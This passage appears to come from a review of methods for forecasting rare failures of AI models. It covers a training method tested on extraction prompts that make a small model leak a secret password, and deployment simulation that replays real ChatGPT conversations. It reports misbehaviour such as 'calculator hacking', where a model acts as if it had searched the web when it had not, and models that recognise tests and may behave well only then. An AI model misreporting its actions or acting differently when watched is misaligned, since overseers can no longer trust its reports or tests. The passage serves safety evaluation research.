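A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore discards any part of an adjustment that would raise a prompt's score.

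In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. The endings of 0.32% of the prompts were optimised to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, ordinary training improved the forecast about as much as the new method.

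The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

The training pool must already contain the rare kind of prompt, because the algorithm needs scores from a set as large as the deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new grids, but only with kinds of prompts and traps that had appeared in the models' training. The method could make forecasts from small test sets more reliable for known kinds of failure, but there is no evidence that it helps with unknown ones.

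### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation, which takes its test inputs from real use. Before releasing a new model, the developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the previous one. The developer cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next response. A judge then labels any misbehaviour in the responses, and the share of responses with a given label is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the developer measures the real rate with the same judge.

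The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and new model, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates was 0.91. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate.

A high correlation does not guarantee accurate rates, because it would be the same if every forecast were ten times too low. The correlation is also higher because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as simulation. Simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a developer most needs a forecast. Because the same judge labels both sets of responses, a kind of misbehaviour that it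 always misses would be absent from both the forecast and the measured rate.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

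Changes in the inputs had a smaller effect. Even forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of only 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. This is encouraging for misbehaviour that occurs at least a few times per 100,000 responses, but a much rarer failure could depend on a small group of inputs whose frequency changes far more. The sample also left out business customers, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files.

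Real conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones than to the rates for traditional tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, traditional tests might never include the inputs on which it fails.

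Replaying conversations is still direct sampling, so it cannot measure very rare failures. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 used about 700,000 real conversations and could reliably detect only kinds that occur at a rate of at least 2.9 × 10^-5. Even this threshold assumes that the audit would detect anything that occurred ten times or more. At a billion responses a day, a kind of misbehaviour just below the threshold would occur nearly 29,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

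Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the resulting bias. This is importance sampling applied to real inputs, and they have not yet tested it. The method would miss failures that depend on a new model's new abilities, such as using a tool that no earlier model had, if nothing in the old conversations leads the model to use them.
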